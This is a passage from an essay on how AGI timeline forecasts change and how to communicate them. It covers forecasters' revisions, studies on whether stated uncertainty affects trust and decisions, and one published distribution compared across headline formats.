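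Rounding can also make a forecast appear to move when it hasn't. The AI Futures Project plotted a forecast of "2030" at the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's November 2025 forecast of "around 2030" therefore appears about half a year earlier than his January forecast of December 2030, although he may not have changed his mind.

A forecaster's view can change even when the published median does not. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. On a lognormal curve with a σ of 1, a median of mid-2027 would have moved to about the start of 2029 in that time because AGI had not arrived. Unless his curve was much narrower than that, he had come to expect faster progress.

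Over the following year, his forecast moved from 2028 to December 2030, and very little of that change came from time passing without AGI. The made-up April 2025 forecast that illustrated AI 2027's modal year gave a 3% chance of AGI by the end of 2025. Ruling out that 3% after the year ends without AGI makes that forecast's median about a month later.

Lifland's notes give some of the other causes. In July 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He doubled his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036, from roughly 10% to 20%, and moved his median ten years earlier. In July 2025 he moved his AGI median later by two years, partly because he had corrected errors in his model. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved it to 2038 in January 2024, or to 2035 a few months later, which is a good reason for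 forecasters to write down the cause of each change when they make it.

### When the model or the question changes

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because the project now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, so his own AGI median moved by only two years between July and November, when he saw the new model's early results.

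Evidence and modelling choices often change together. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons:

- They switched to a new version of METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.
- They added results for three new AI models.
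- They shortened their estimates of how long this task length takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

The new test results are evidence about AI, the switch of versions changed how AI is measured, and Kokotajlo's lower requirement is a judgement about what the milestone takes. The update doesn't break the move down by cause, but the effect of the lower requirement can be roughly estimated. Cutting the requirement to a third saves log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months at 4 months per doubling. That would be around a third of his total move, though the group's full model doesn't assume a constant doubling time.

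In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they hadn't been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supporting documents implied that the forecasts did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed no slowdown. The group decided that all its forecasts would now assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. In the same update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. Removing the possibility of a slowdown makes a forecast earlier even if nothing else changes, so the new assumption may explain part of these shifts.

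A crowd's median can move without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose five people have medians of 2028, 2030, 2035, 2045 and 2060, so the group's median is 2035. If two newcomers join with 2027 and 2029, it becomes 2030. Newcomers can shift the Metaculus community median too, although the site combines whole distributions. A journalist who compares last year's Metaculus median for "weakly general AI" with this year's for the "first general AI system" is comparing answers to different questions, so the difference doesn't show that anyone changed their forecast.

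### What people infer from a revision

People see a revised forecast as part of a trend. In *Forecasting forecasts*, Hohle and Teigen (2015) ran five studies in which experts gave the probability of landslides, earthquakes or effects of climate change, then revised it. In every study, participants expected the next revision to go in the same direction, even though they had seen only two forecasts. A "moderate" landslide risk also seemed more worrying to them if the expert had previously called it low than if she had called it high. *When probabilities change* (Hohle and Teigen, 2019) found that this trend effect persisted when people thought about the forecast more deliberately.

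Revisions also change how near an event feels. Pacific Standard's *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which Maglio and Polman told passers-by that an extinction had a 30% chance of happening. People who heard that this figure had recently gone up felt the extinction was 36% closer than people who heard it had gone down. They found the same effect with forecasts about the weather, climate change and male birth control pills. If this also applies to AGI, "30% by 2030" will feel more urgent after a forecast of 20% than after one of 40%.

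For a well-calibrated probability by a fixed date, the trend effect is a mistake, because the forecaster should already have included any change she expects. For a median it is partly right, since the date will drift later if AGI doesn't arrive. The history of AI forecasts also supports the public's instinct more than the theory does. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five being earlier would have been 1 in 32, although one of them coincided with a new milestone. In 2021 he was deliberately discounting the views of people in AI safety, because he thought the field attracted people who expected AGI soon. He may have been too slow to drop that discount. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the November 2026 revisions, many of which he thought corrected a "failure to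 update previously".

Kokotajlo's median moved later several times in the year before January 2026, but in April it moved earlier. The April update was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A reader who extended the trend in January would have been wrong.

Most research on whether revising a forecast makes the forecaster look competent or unreliable comes from weather and climate. Fowler (2011), in *Is Change Good?*, warned that people may think that forecasts that change often are poor or even random. She also pointed out that anyone who plans around an early forecast has to keep changing the plan. According to *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, forecasters believe that consistency matters for trust, and can be reluctant to revise a forecast even when they have newer and possibly more accurate information. An AGI forecaster who gives in to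 this reluctance will later have to make several revisions in the same direction, which can lead people to expect further revisions that way.

Trust in a forecaster can also depend on whether the new range is narrower or wider than the old one. In an experiment that Løhre (2015) presented on a conference poster, people read two successive forecast ranges for climate change. They trusted the scientist more, and thought the ability to predict climate change had improved more, when the second range was narrower than the first. The same final range seemed more trustworthy when it followed a wider range than when it followed a narrower one.

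This is a problem for AGI forecasters because an honest range can widen with time. The invented forecaster's 80% interval grows from about 17 years at publication to about 20 if five years pass without AGI or other relevant news. If people react as they did to the climate ranges, they will think she is less competent even though she has applied her original forecast correctly. She might reduce this risk by explaining in advance how her range will change if AGI doesn't arrive, though nobody seems to have tested whether this works.

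### A like-for-like notice

A notice of revision should name the milestone and the statistic, give the statistic's old and new values, explain why the forecast moved, and state any condition it depends on. If the milestone or condition has changed, the forecaster should also give her new forecast on the old terms, or say that she can't. Notices like this would have prevented most of the newspaper errors of January 2026, when journalists compared an old mode with new dates of other kinds.

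A forecaster can separate the causes by first working out where her old forecast would stand today if she had learned only that AGI hasn't arrived. Suppose the invented forecaster finds after 1.8 years that progress has been slower than she expected. She now thinks the median remaining wait is 6.2 years, with the same σ of 1, which puts her median at year 8.

| Forecast | Median | Chance of AGI by year 10 |
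|---|---|---|
| Original | Year 5 | 76% |
| Same forecast after 1.8 years without AGI | Year 6.1 | 71% |
| New forecast, after the evidence of slow progress | Year 8 | 61% |

Her notice could read: "My median for AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work has moved from year 5 to year 8. About one year of that shift comes from the passage of time, and two come from slower progress than I expected. My chance of arrival by year 10 has fallen from 76% to 61%. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown." If she had also replaced her model, she could run the old and new versions on the same data to measure the difference between their forecasts.

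A short announcement can include most of this. In November 2026, Lifland announced his new median for SAR, gave the old value beside it, and named the cause, METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. He left out only the condition, which was in the group's full update. In August, Kokotajlo's headline forecast was November 2027 for the Automated Coder, and in November it was 2027 for SAR. Readers who compared only these headlines could have concluded that almost nothing had changed, because the switch to a more advanced milestone hid most of the move.

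A notice should also explain how far outsiders can check the cause. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce their estimate, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Other forecasters can see that Lifland moved his median by three years and why, but they can't examine the data to decide whether to move theirs as far.

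## Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

A common objection to publishing a range is that people ignore or distrust experts who won't name a date. In the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a researcher who makes population projections for local councils reports that planners usually want one number for each year. The researcher had assumed that decision-makers dislike uncertainty, but abandoned that assumption after reading some of the experiments below.

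The objection that stating uncertainty reduces trust could mean that people believe the forecast less, think less of the forecaster, or make worse decisions with the forecast. A format can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a reader who learns that "2030" stands for anything from 2027 to 2050 should rely less on that date, but she may think better of the forecaster for telling her.

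### Trust in numbers and in the people behind them

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people that measured trust in a number separately from trust in its source. In one experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest saw the estimate with a statement that there was some uncertainty around it and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

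The table gives the pooled results of the four experiments. Each figure is the difference, in standard deviations, from people who saw only the estimate.

| What people rated | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a statement that it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number is | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range slightly lowered trust in the number and barely affected trust in its source, while the vague statement lowered trust in the number much more. If trust follows a bell curve, the range's fall of 0.15 standard deviations moves the average person from the 50th percentile to the 44th, and the vague statement's fall of 0.55 moves them to the 29th. Daniel Kokotajlo's "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" resembles the vague statement, and a range would probably have reduced trust in him less.

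The central estimate seems to matter too. In another of the experiments, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" had no significant effect on their trust in the number, but giving only the range lowered trust by about a third of a standard deviation. Only about 150 people saw each version, and the researchers didn't repeat the comparison. The result still gives AGI forecasters a reason to report the median along with the range.

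Van der Bles and colleagues then tested a real article on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Readers who also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure slightly more uncertain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The readers had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians, so the result is weak evidence about a hostile audience. The experiment on migration figures is better evidence about such an audience, because people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less. The range affected them no differently from anyone else.

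All of these numbers described the past or the present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) also tested a forecast in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In May 2020 they told 2,309 British people either how many people had died of COVID-19 each day in the past week or how many were forecast to die each day in the coming week. The forecast was 591, with a range of 371 to 1,081. The range extended further above the forecast than below it, just as ranges for AGI forecasts extend further on the late side. Giving a range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source, for either past deaths or forecast deaths.

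That study could reliably detect only effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed one as small as the 0.15 in the table. People who saw the range also rated the number no more uncertain than people who didn't. Some may have ignored the range, which would explain why it didn't lower their trust. In a larger survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries, Kerr and colleagues did find a small loss of trust in the number, 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and no significant loss of trust in the source.

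Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment whose results differ from theirs. People who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number, and the researchers concluded that ranges reduce public confidence. The results may differ partly because these researchers asked about trust in scientists in general, while Kerr and colleagues asked about trust in the people who produced the number.

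People can also react in opposite ways when the average effect is small. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a reanalysis of studies on environmental health risks, in which between 25% and 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust in the information, while more-educated women generally wanted to see it. A forecaster who publishes a range can therefore expect some people to trust her less, even if average trust barely changes.

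### Advisers who sound unsure

People may dislike an adviser's hesitant manner without disliking uncertain advice. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested these reactions separately in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), using 11 studies with 4,806 people. In most of the studies, participants predicted the results of sports games after reading advice based on betting odds. Some advisers said that the Chicago Cubs would win, and others gave the Cubs a 57% chance. Both kinds of adviser sometimes began with "I am not sure, but".

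Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they weren't sure. They rated a forecast of a 57% chance of victory higher than a flat prediction of victory, and a range of scores no lower than a single score. However, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes that the word "probably" lowered the ratings of otherwise confident advisers. "There is a 60% chance that AGI arrives by 2030" therefore has a form that people liked, unlike "AGI will probably arrive by 2030", which has the form they liked least.

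When participants had to choose between an adviser who made a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate chance, more than 80% chose the second. However, their preference for uncertain advice was stronger when the stated probability was higher, so it may help less when an AGI forecaster's headline figure is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

Those ratings covered both the advice and the adviser, and people don't always act on advice they rate highly. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) measured what people did. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made their own predictions and then saw an adviser's best guess, with or without a range. In most of the studies, they then chose which prediction to submit for a cash bonus. In the ten studies about sport, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's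 guess when it came with a range. The effect was reversed in only one of the 12 studies.

The three-point gain is small, but if stating uncertainty reduced trust, we would expect a loss. The gain was about the same whether the range covered 75% or 95% of the probability, and whether or not people had seen the adviser's past results.

Palmeira and Heath, in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people see a forecaster as more expert when her confidence varies across predictions, even if this lowers her average confidence. Someone who gives one AI milestone a 95% chance of arriving next year, another 40% and AGI 10% may therefore seem to know more than someone who is confident about all three.

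### Known limits and unknowable factors

Sea-level forecasts are closer to AGI forecasts because they reach decades ahead, so nobody can check them soon. In 2019 Lauren Howe and four colleagues published an experiment in which a representative sample of Americans read scientists' predictions of sea-level rise. Some saw only the most likely rise, some also saw the worst case, and some saw both the best and the worst case.

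People trusted the scientists more and were more accepting of their message when given both ends of the range, but not when given only the worst case. An AI company that says AGI "could come as early as 2026" also gives only one end of its range, so it may not gain trust either.

Half of the participants also read a warning that "storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways". *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a post about the research, explains that this warning undermined the benefit of giving both limits. Stanford News (2019) reports that with the warning, the share of people with high trust in the scientists was 4.9 percentage points lower than among those who saw only the most likely rise.

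This gives some support to Eli Lifland's worry that a prominent warning would lead readers to dismiss the AI 2027 timelines forecast. But leaving out a true warning to keep readers' trust would be a poor solution. Forecasters can instead widen their ranges to allow for what their models may have missed, as Lifland did for the Automated Coder, and tell readers they have done so. Howe and colleagues' warning was about damage outside the scientists' range, so a warning about errors the range already allows for might reduce trust less.

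The late end of an AGI forecast is harder to communicate than the upper end of a sea-level forecast. Sea-level rise has a plausible worst case, but AGI might never arrive, so a forecast of "2027 to 2070, or later, or never" has no upper limit. Readers could take it as an incomplete range or as an admission that nobody can know.

### Whether probabilities improve decisions

Trust is useful only if it helps people decide well. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc have tested forecasts on this measure, and argue in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012) that people decide better with a probability than with a single value. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), LeClerc describes an experiment in which 304 students managed a road maintenance company through 120 winter days. Each day they could spend $1,000 of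 play money on salt, or save it and risk a $6,000 fine if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting saves money on average when the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

Every student saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of frost, as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and others saw a computer's advice on whether to salt. LeClerc compared the average long-run cost of each choice with that of the best choice.

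| Forecast | Average loss per day, compared with the best choice | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage chance of frost | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 with frost | $205 | 2.8 |

Students who saw the chance of frost lost about a third less than those who saw only the temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. The advice didn't significantly improve decisions or trust, although it was based on the same probabilities and following it would have given the best result every time.

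These results come from the roughly 150 students who began with fairly accurate forecasts and moved on to worse ones. The other students began with temperature forecasts that were off by an average of 6.5°F, twice the error of the better set. Seeing the chance of frost did not significantly improve their decisions or their trust, even after the forecasts improved. The stated chances of frost were well calibrated in both sets, so misstated uncertainty does not explain the lack of benefit.

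Few of the students worked out how to use a probability. Only 2 of the 155 who saw one described comparing the cost of salt with the fine. Those who said they salted above a certain chance of frost gave an average threshold of 31%, so they would have ignored a 20% chance, even though it was high enough to justify salting. Officials who see a 20% chance of early AGI could make the same mistake.

Joslyn and LeClerc's review of this research, *Decisions With Uncertainty*, concludes that numerical uncertainty estimates help people take precautions, but that the benefit depends critically on how forecasters express the uncertainty. More trust doesn't guarantee better decisions. In two of Gaertig and Simmons's later studies, some or all of the advice was random, and people would have done better to keep their own predictions. Adding a range increased the persuasiveness of good and bad advice by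 about the same amount.

### What could fail for AGI

Ranges as wide as those for AGI may reduce trust more than narrower ones. In Kerr and colleagues' studies, the upper end was at most twice the central figure. In August 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about 3.4 years away and his 90th percentile about 44 years away, which is 13 times as far. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of a range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, but their doubled range still extended only about 10% above and below the estimate. A reader who would accept a range of 371 to 1,081 deaths may still conclude from "2027 to 2070" that the forecaster knows nothing.

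People may also think that someone knows when AGI will arrive. In a conference talk, Rude (2023) predicted that experts who give a single value will seem more credible when the answer looks knowable, and those who give a range will seem more credible when it looks random. The result of a baseball game looks random, but the head of an AI company has seen unreleased models and sets the company's research schedule, so the public could reasonably expect him to know the date and take a range from him as evasion.

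Forecasters who state uncertainty are more likely to lose trust to a confident rival when nobody can check who is right. Gaertig and Simmons cite earlier research in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily find out how accurate the advisers had been. The students in the salt study learned the temperature after every decision, and the sports fans could check most results within hours. But someone who hears "2027" from one expert and "10% by 2027, 50% by 2035" from another may wait decades to find out which was right.

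The largest gap in the evidence is how people react when experts disagree. None of the experiments on ranges showed people two experts whose ranges barely overlapped, although such disagreement is common in AGI forecasts. If one expert's 80% interval is 2027 to 2032 and another's is 2035 to 2070, each implies that the other is probably wrong, and a reader may stop trusting both. Single dates of 2029 and 2045 would conflict just as much. But ranges might make the problem worse by showing that each expert allowed for error and still arrived at a range that conflicts with the other's.

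The finding most likely to hold for AGI is that a numerical range reduces trust less than a vague admission of uncertainty does, because studies have found this on several subjects and in many countries. The improvement in decisions is the least certain to carry over, because the students knew exactly what salt and frost would cost. The invented forecaster from the first section, whose median was five years, gave AGI an 18% chance of arriving within two. An official who knew that preparing would cost a tenth of the damage it prevented should prepare for that possibility, but would have wrongly waited if told only "five years". Nobody knows either cost for AGI to within a factor of ten, so a real official might understand the 18%, trust the forecaster, and still not know whether to prepare.

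## One forecast written in several formats

This section compares formats using a distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo published in January 2026 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent to AGI. Toby Ord used the same distribution as the main example in his essay for Forethought. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, so the numbers below are not his current view.

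His density curve peaked in 2028 and had a long late tail. The published figures give seven points on the cumulative curve:

| Date | Chance that TED-AI has arrived |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | 10% |
| End of 2028 | 27% |
| 20 January 2029 | 28% |
| December 2030 | 50% |
| January 2033 | 63% |
| January 2037 | 76% |
| Some time after 2050 | 90% |

Ord gives only the year of the median, so the month comes from the AI Futures Project. The figures for January 2029, 2033 and 2037 are running totals of the shares Ord gives for each US presidential term. When he gives those shares, he calls the milestone "transformative AI", a term he defines differently elsewhere in the essay. But he almost certainly took the 28% for the current term and the 27% by the end of 2028 from the same curve, because the two figures are so close.

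The distribution that Kokotajlo published on 30 December 2025 can't fill the gaps in this table, because it has 6% of the probability after 2050, while the January distribution has more than 10% there.

### A single year

The shortest version is "AGI in 2030." A reader can learn almost nothing about the distribution from it, not even whether 2030 is the median or the most likely year.

The headline, taken literally, also describes an unlikely event. Kokotajlo's cumulative probability rose by 22 percentage points between January 2029 and December 2030, or about 12 points a year. The probability per year was already falling during this period, so his forecast implied at most about a 12% chance of arrival in 2030.

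Rounding also distorts the forecast. Ord turns 2030 into "4 years", but December 2030 was nearly five years away when Kokotajlo made the forecast. If people take "4 years" to mean three to five years, as Ord expects, they will think of early 2029 to early 2031. Kokotajlo gave that period a probability of about 23%.

A wrong impression of this kind is hard to correct. The AI Futures Project, which says it "cannot confidently predict a specific year", wrote to the publications that had muddled its dates in January. In the discussion of its correction, it reported that only one publication had replied, and it denied any mistake.

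### A median with an 80% interval

A forecaster with room for one sentence could write, "There is a 50% chance of AGI by December 2030, and an 80% chance that it arrives between early 2027 and some time after 2050." This gives a reader who understands percentiles three points on the curve.

She can't see the peak in 2028, and she may not notice how unevenly the probability is spread within the interval. There is a 40% probability on each side of the median, but the part before it covers just under four years and the part after it covers at least twenty. If she assumes that the best guess is in the middle of the interval, she will settle on about 2039, but Kokotajlo gave TED-AI more than a 76% chance of arriving by then.

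The open end is also a problem because "some time after 2050" could mean 2051 or 2150. Journalists will be tempted to shorten the range to "2027 to 2050", and the temperature experiments suggest that some readers would then think AGI will start to arrive in 2027 and finish arriving in 2050.

### Probabilities by fixed dates

Four of the figures in the table would make a compact forecast: 27% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030, 63% by the end of 2032 and 76% by the end of 2036. (The last two apply to the following January, but the difference is far less than a percentage point.) A reader can subtract one figure from another to find the chance for the period between them, such as 23% for 2029 and 2030 together. A reader can also check a date that matters to her. For example, a student who will finish a doctorate at the end of 2032 can see that Kokotajlo thought TED-AI would probably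 arrive before then.

This format also hides the peak unless the reader divides each difference by the number of years it covers. The list stops at 2036, so it needs a last line, "later or never: 24%". Without that line, people may think the forecast ends there.

The most likely misreading comes from the word "by". "By 2029" can mean before 2029 begins or before it ends. In this forecast, the first has a probability of about 27% and the second about 40%, a larger difference than many forecast revisions make. Writing "by the end of 2029" removes the ambiguity. Some readers may also take 63% as the share of human work that AI will do, and people make a similar mistake with rain forecasts.

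### A count of futures

A frequency statement might read, "In about 3 of 10 such futures, AI matches top experts by the end of 2028." It's easy to picture, and it makes clear that the other seven futures turn out differently. But a single statement gives only one point on the curve, so it doesn't show when AGI arrives in those seven.

Counting 100 futures makes room for all of them:

- TED-AI arrives by the end of 2028 in 27.
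- It arrives in 2029 or 2030 in 23.
- It arrives between 2031 and 2036 in 26.
- It arrives later, or never, in 24.

These groups are so nearly equal that one sentence can give the whole forecast without percentages: TED-AI was about equally likely to arrive by the end of 2028, in 2029 or 2030, between 2031 and 2036, or after that if at all. The first three periods cover about three, two and six years, and the last has no end, so a reader can also see that the forecast leans towards the near future and has a long tail. This works for Kokotajlo's January forecast because the dates dividing it into quarters of the probability fall close to the ends of calendar years, whereas other forecasts would need less tidy dates.

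The 27% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2028 was Kokotajlo's all-things-considered forecast, not a simulation result. The word "futures" may mislead people about this, because the AI Futures Project also runs thousands of simulations, and a reader could reasonably suppose that TED-AI arrived by that date in 27% of them. A forecaster who uses this format should say whose judgement the count expresses.

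### Presidential terms

Ord divides the same forecast by US presidential term. The last column is the share divided by the number of years, counting the three that remained in the current term:

| Term | Chance of arrival | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 9.3 points |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 8.8 points |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 3.3 points |
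| Later | 24% | |

An official can see at once that the current government has a better than 1 in 4 chance of having to deal with TED-AI, and that the next one is somewhat more likely to face it. The split is also easy to update. If the current term ended without TED-AI and Kokotajlo had learned nothing else, the next term's chance would rise from 35% to 35/72, or about 49%.

Splitting the forecast by term loses the timing within each term and can mislead people about which period is most likely. The next term has the largest share of the probability only because it is a year longer than what remained of the current term. The most likely single year, 2028, falls in the current term.

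Ord warns against treating the second row as correct just because it has the highest probability. A government that did so would give up the chance to hedge against AGI arriving early and to use the extra time if it arrives late. It would also be planning for an outcome that Kokotajlo thought had a 65% chance of not happening.

The method works with any planning period, so readers outside the United States who find these periods arbitrary could use others, such as the life of a pension fund's investments or a child's years at school.

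None of these formats shows whether the forecast allows for governments slowing AI down, so each needs an added condition. Nobody outside the group can be sure what that condition was for the January forecast, because Lifland and colleagues didn't settle the question until August.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues that almost nobody has good grounds for publishing a narrower distribution, even though it might avoid these difficulties by losing less information in a headline. A narrower distribution gives too little weight to well-informed people who disagree. Many of them come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge. Ord also points out that when equals disagree, the other person is right about half the time.

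Ord adds that many of the experts are very uncertain. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks blending the three would be a reasonable choice for a reader. Epoch AI collected leading forecasts the same year, and every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

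The AI Futures Project responds to the same disagreement by building its own forecast instead of trusting the experts', because it thinks most of them haven't thought much about forecasting AGI. This is a fair objection to giving every expert equal weight, but it doesn't justify a narrow forecast, because the group's own methods disagree too. In December 2025 Kokotajlo felt that the Automated Coder, which would replace an AI company's programmers, couldn't be more than five years away. Extending the growth in task length as a plain exponential moved his model's date to 2034, while using the faster recent growth gave 2030. He also worried about relying so heavily on one measure, and these doubts led him to widen his forecast in both directions.

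Ord's argument is therefore a strong one against narrow forecasts. It is much less useful for deciding where the middle of a forecast should be, because a reader who blends three experts' forecasts still has to decide how much to trust each expert.

### Does "no idea when" mislead less than "4 years"?

Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's distribution to a smart policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". AGI could arrive anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a 1 in 5 chance that it falls outside that range. Ord admits that this undersells the forecast but thinks it is a much better summary than "4 years".

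It undersells it by a lot. Laplace's rule, which the first section applied to AGI, is close to what a person with no idea would use, because its only input is the number of years without success. Counting 69 failures from 1956 to the end of 2025, it gives a chance of

1 − 70/(70 + 11) ≈ 14%

that AGI arrives within the next eleven years. Kokotajlo gave TED-AI 76% over the same period. He also thought it had almost a 3 in 4 chance of not arriving by the end of 2028. Both are substantial claims that many experts would dispute, and "no idea" conceals them.

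The policymaker's full summary is much better than its opening words because it includes a near date, a far date and the chance that AGI arrives outside that range. But a listener will probably assume the whole 1 in 5 chance lies beyond the sixth term, when half of it is the chance that AGI arrives within the first year.

A newspaper could easily quote "no idea" and drop the rest, and people might then conclude that there is nothing to prepare for. Ord also sees this danger, and gives the example of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider no eruption credible. He expects many government ministers to treat uncertainty about AI the same way, by choosing whichever date suits them. Others may wait for the uncertainty to clear up, but he thinks it is very unlikely to do so before the events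 arrive, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

"No idea" is safer than "4 years" for someone who would otherwise bet everything on 2030, but less safe for someone who would otherwise do nothing. Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival, so "no idea" seems a poor choice for his intended audience. A slightly longer answer, "Nobody knows, but there is about a 1 in 4 chance by the end of 2028 and a 1 in 4 chance that it takes until after 2036", is as honest about the uncertainty and doesn't suggest that every date is equally plausible.

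### If a headline has room for one number

The best single number depends on the decision a reader has to make.

The median, December 2030, suits someone who loses as much by expecting AGI a year too early as by expecting it a year too late. It is also a reasonable number for comparing forecasters. But in most practical decisions, one of these errors does more harm than the other. A city, for example, could lose far more by preparing for a flood a year late than the money it would waste by preparing a year early.

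The 10th percentile, early 2027, suits people who must have something ready in time and can accept only a 1 in 10 risk of being late. In January 2026, people using it needed an emergency plan that would take about a year or less, which ruled out relying on a treaty or a new institution. In a headline, though, "2027" would look like a prediction, and readers of AI 2027 have made that mistake before. The 10th percentile also hides any disagreement between forecasters about how late AGI might arrive.

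The probability of AGI by a near date, such as 28% by January 2029, is useful to anyone whose decision has a deadline. For example, an official can justify preparing for AGI during this presidential term when the preparations would cost less than 28% of the damage they would prevent if AGI arrived by then.

A probability distribution also helps people choose between short and long projects, because a median alone isn't enough to work out how likely AI is to arrive before a project has an impact. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. If the book is worthless once such AI arrives, it keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Kokotajlo's January forecast gave TED-AI about a 51% chance over five years, so the same book would keep a little under half. Either author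 might still write it, because, as Ord notes, a person's best option is often several times better than the next best.

The probability by a near date seems the best of the three for a general audience, because the headline has to state the odds as well as the date. Its weakness is that the writer chooses the date. From the same forecast, one newspaper could print "10% chance by early 2027" and another "76% chance by January 2037", and their readers would get opposite impressions of how soon Kokotajlo expected AGI.
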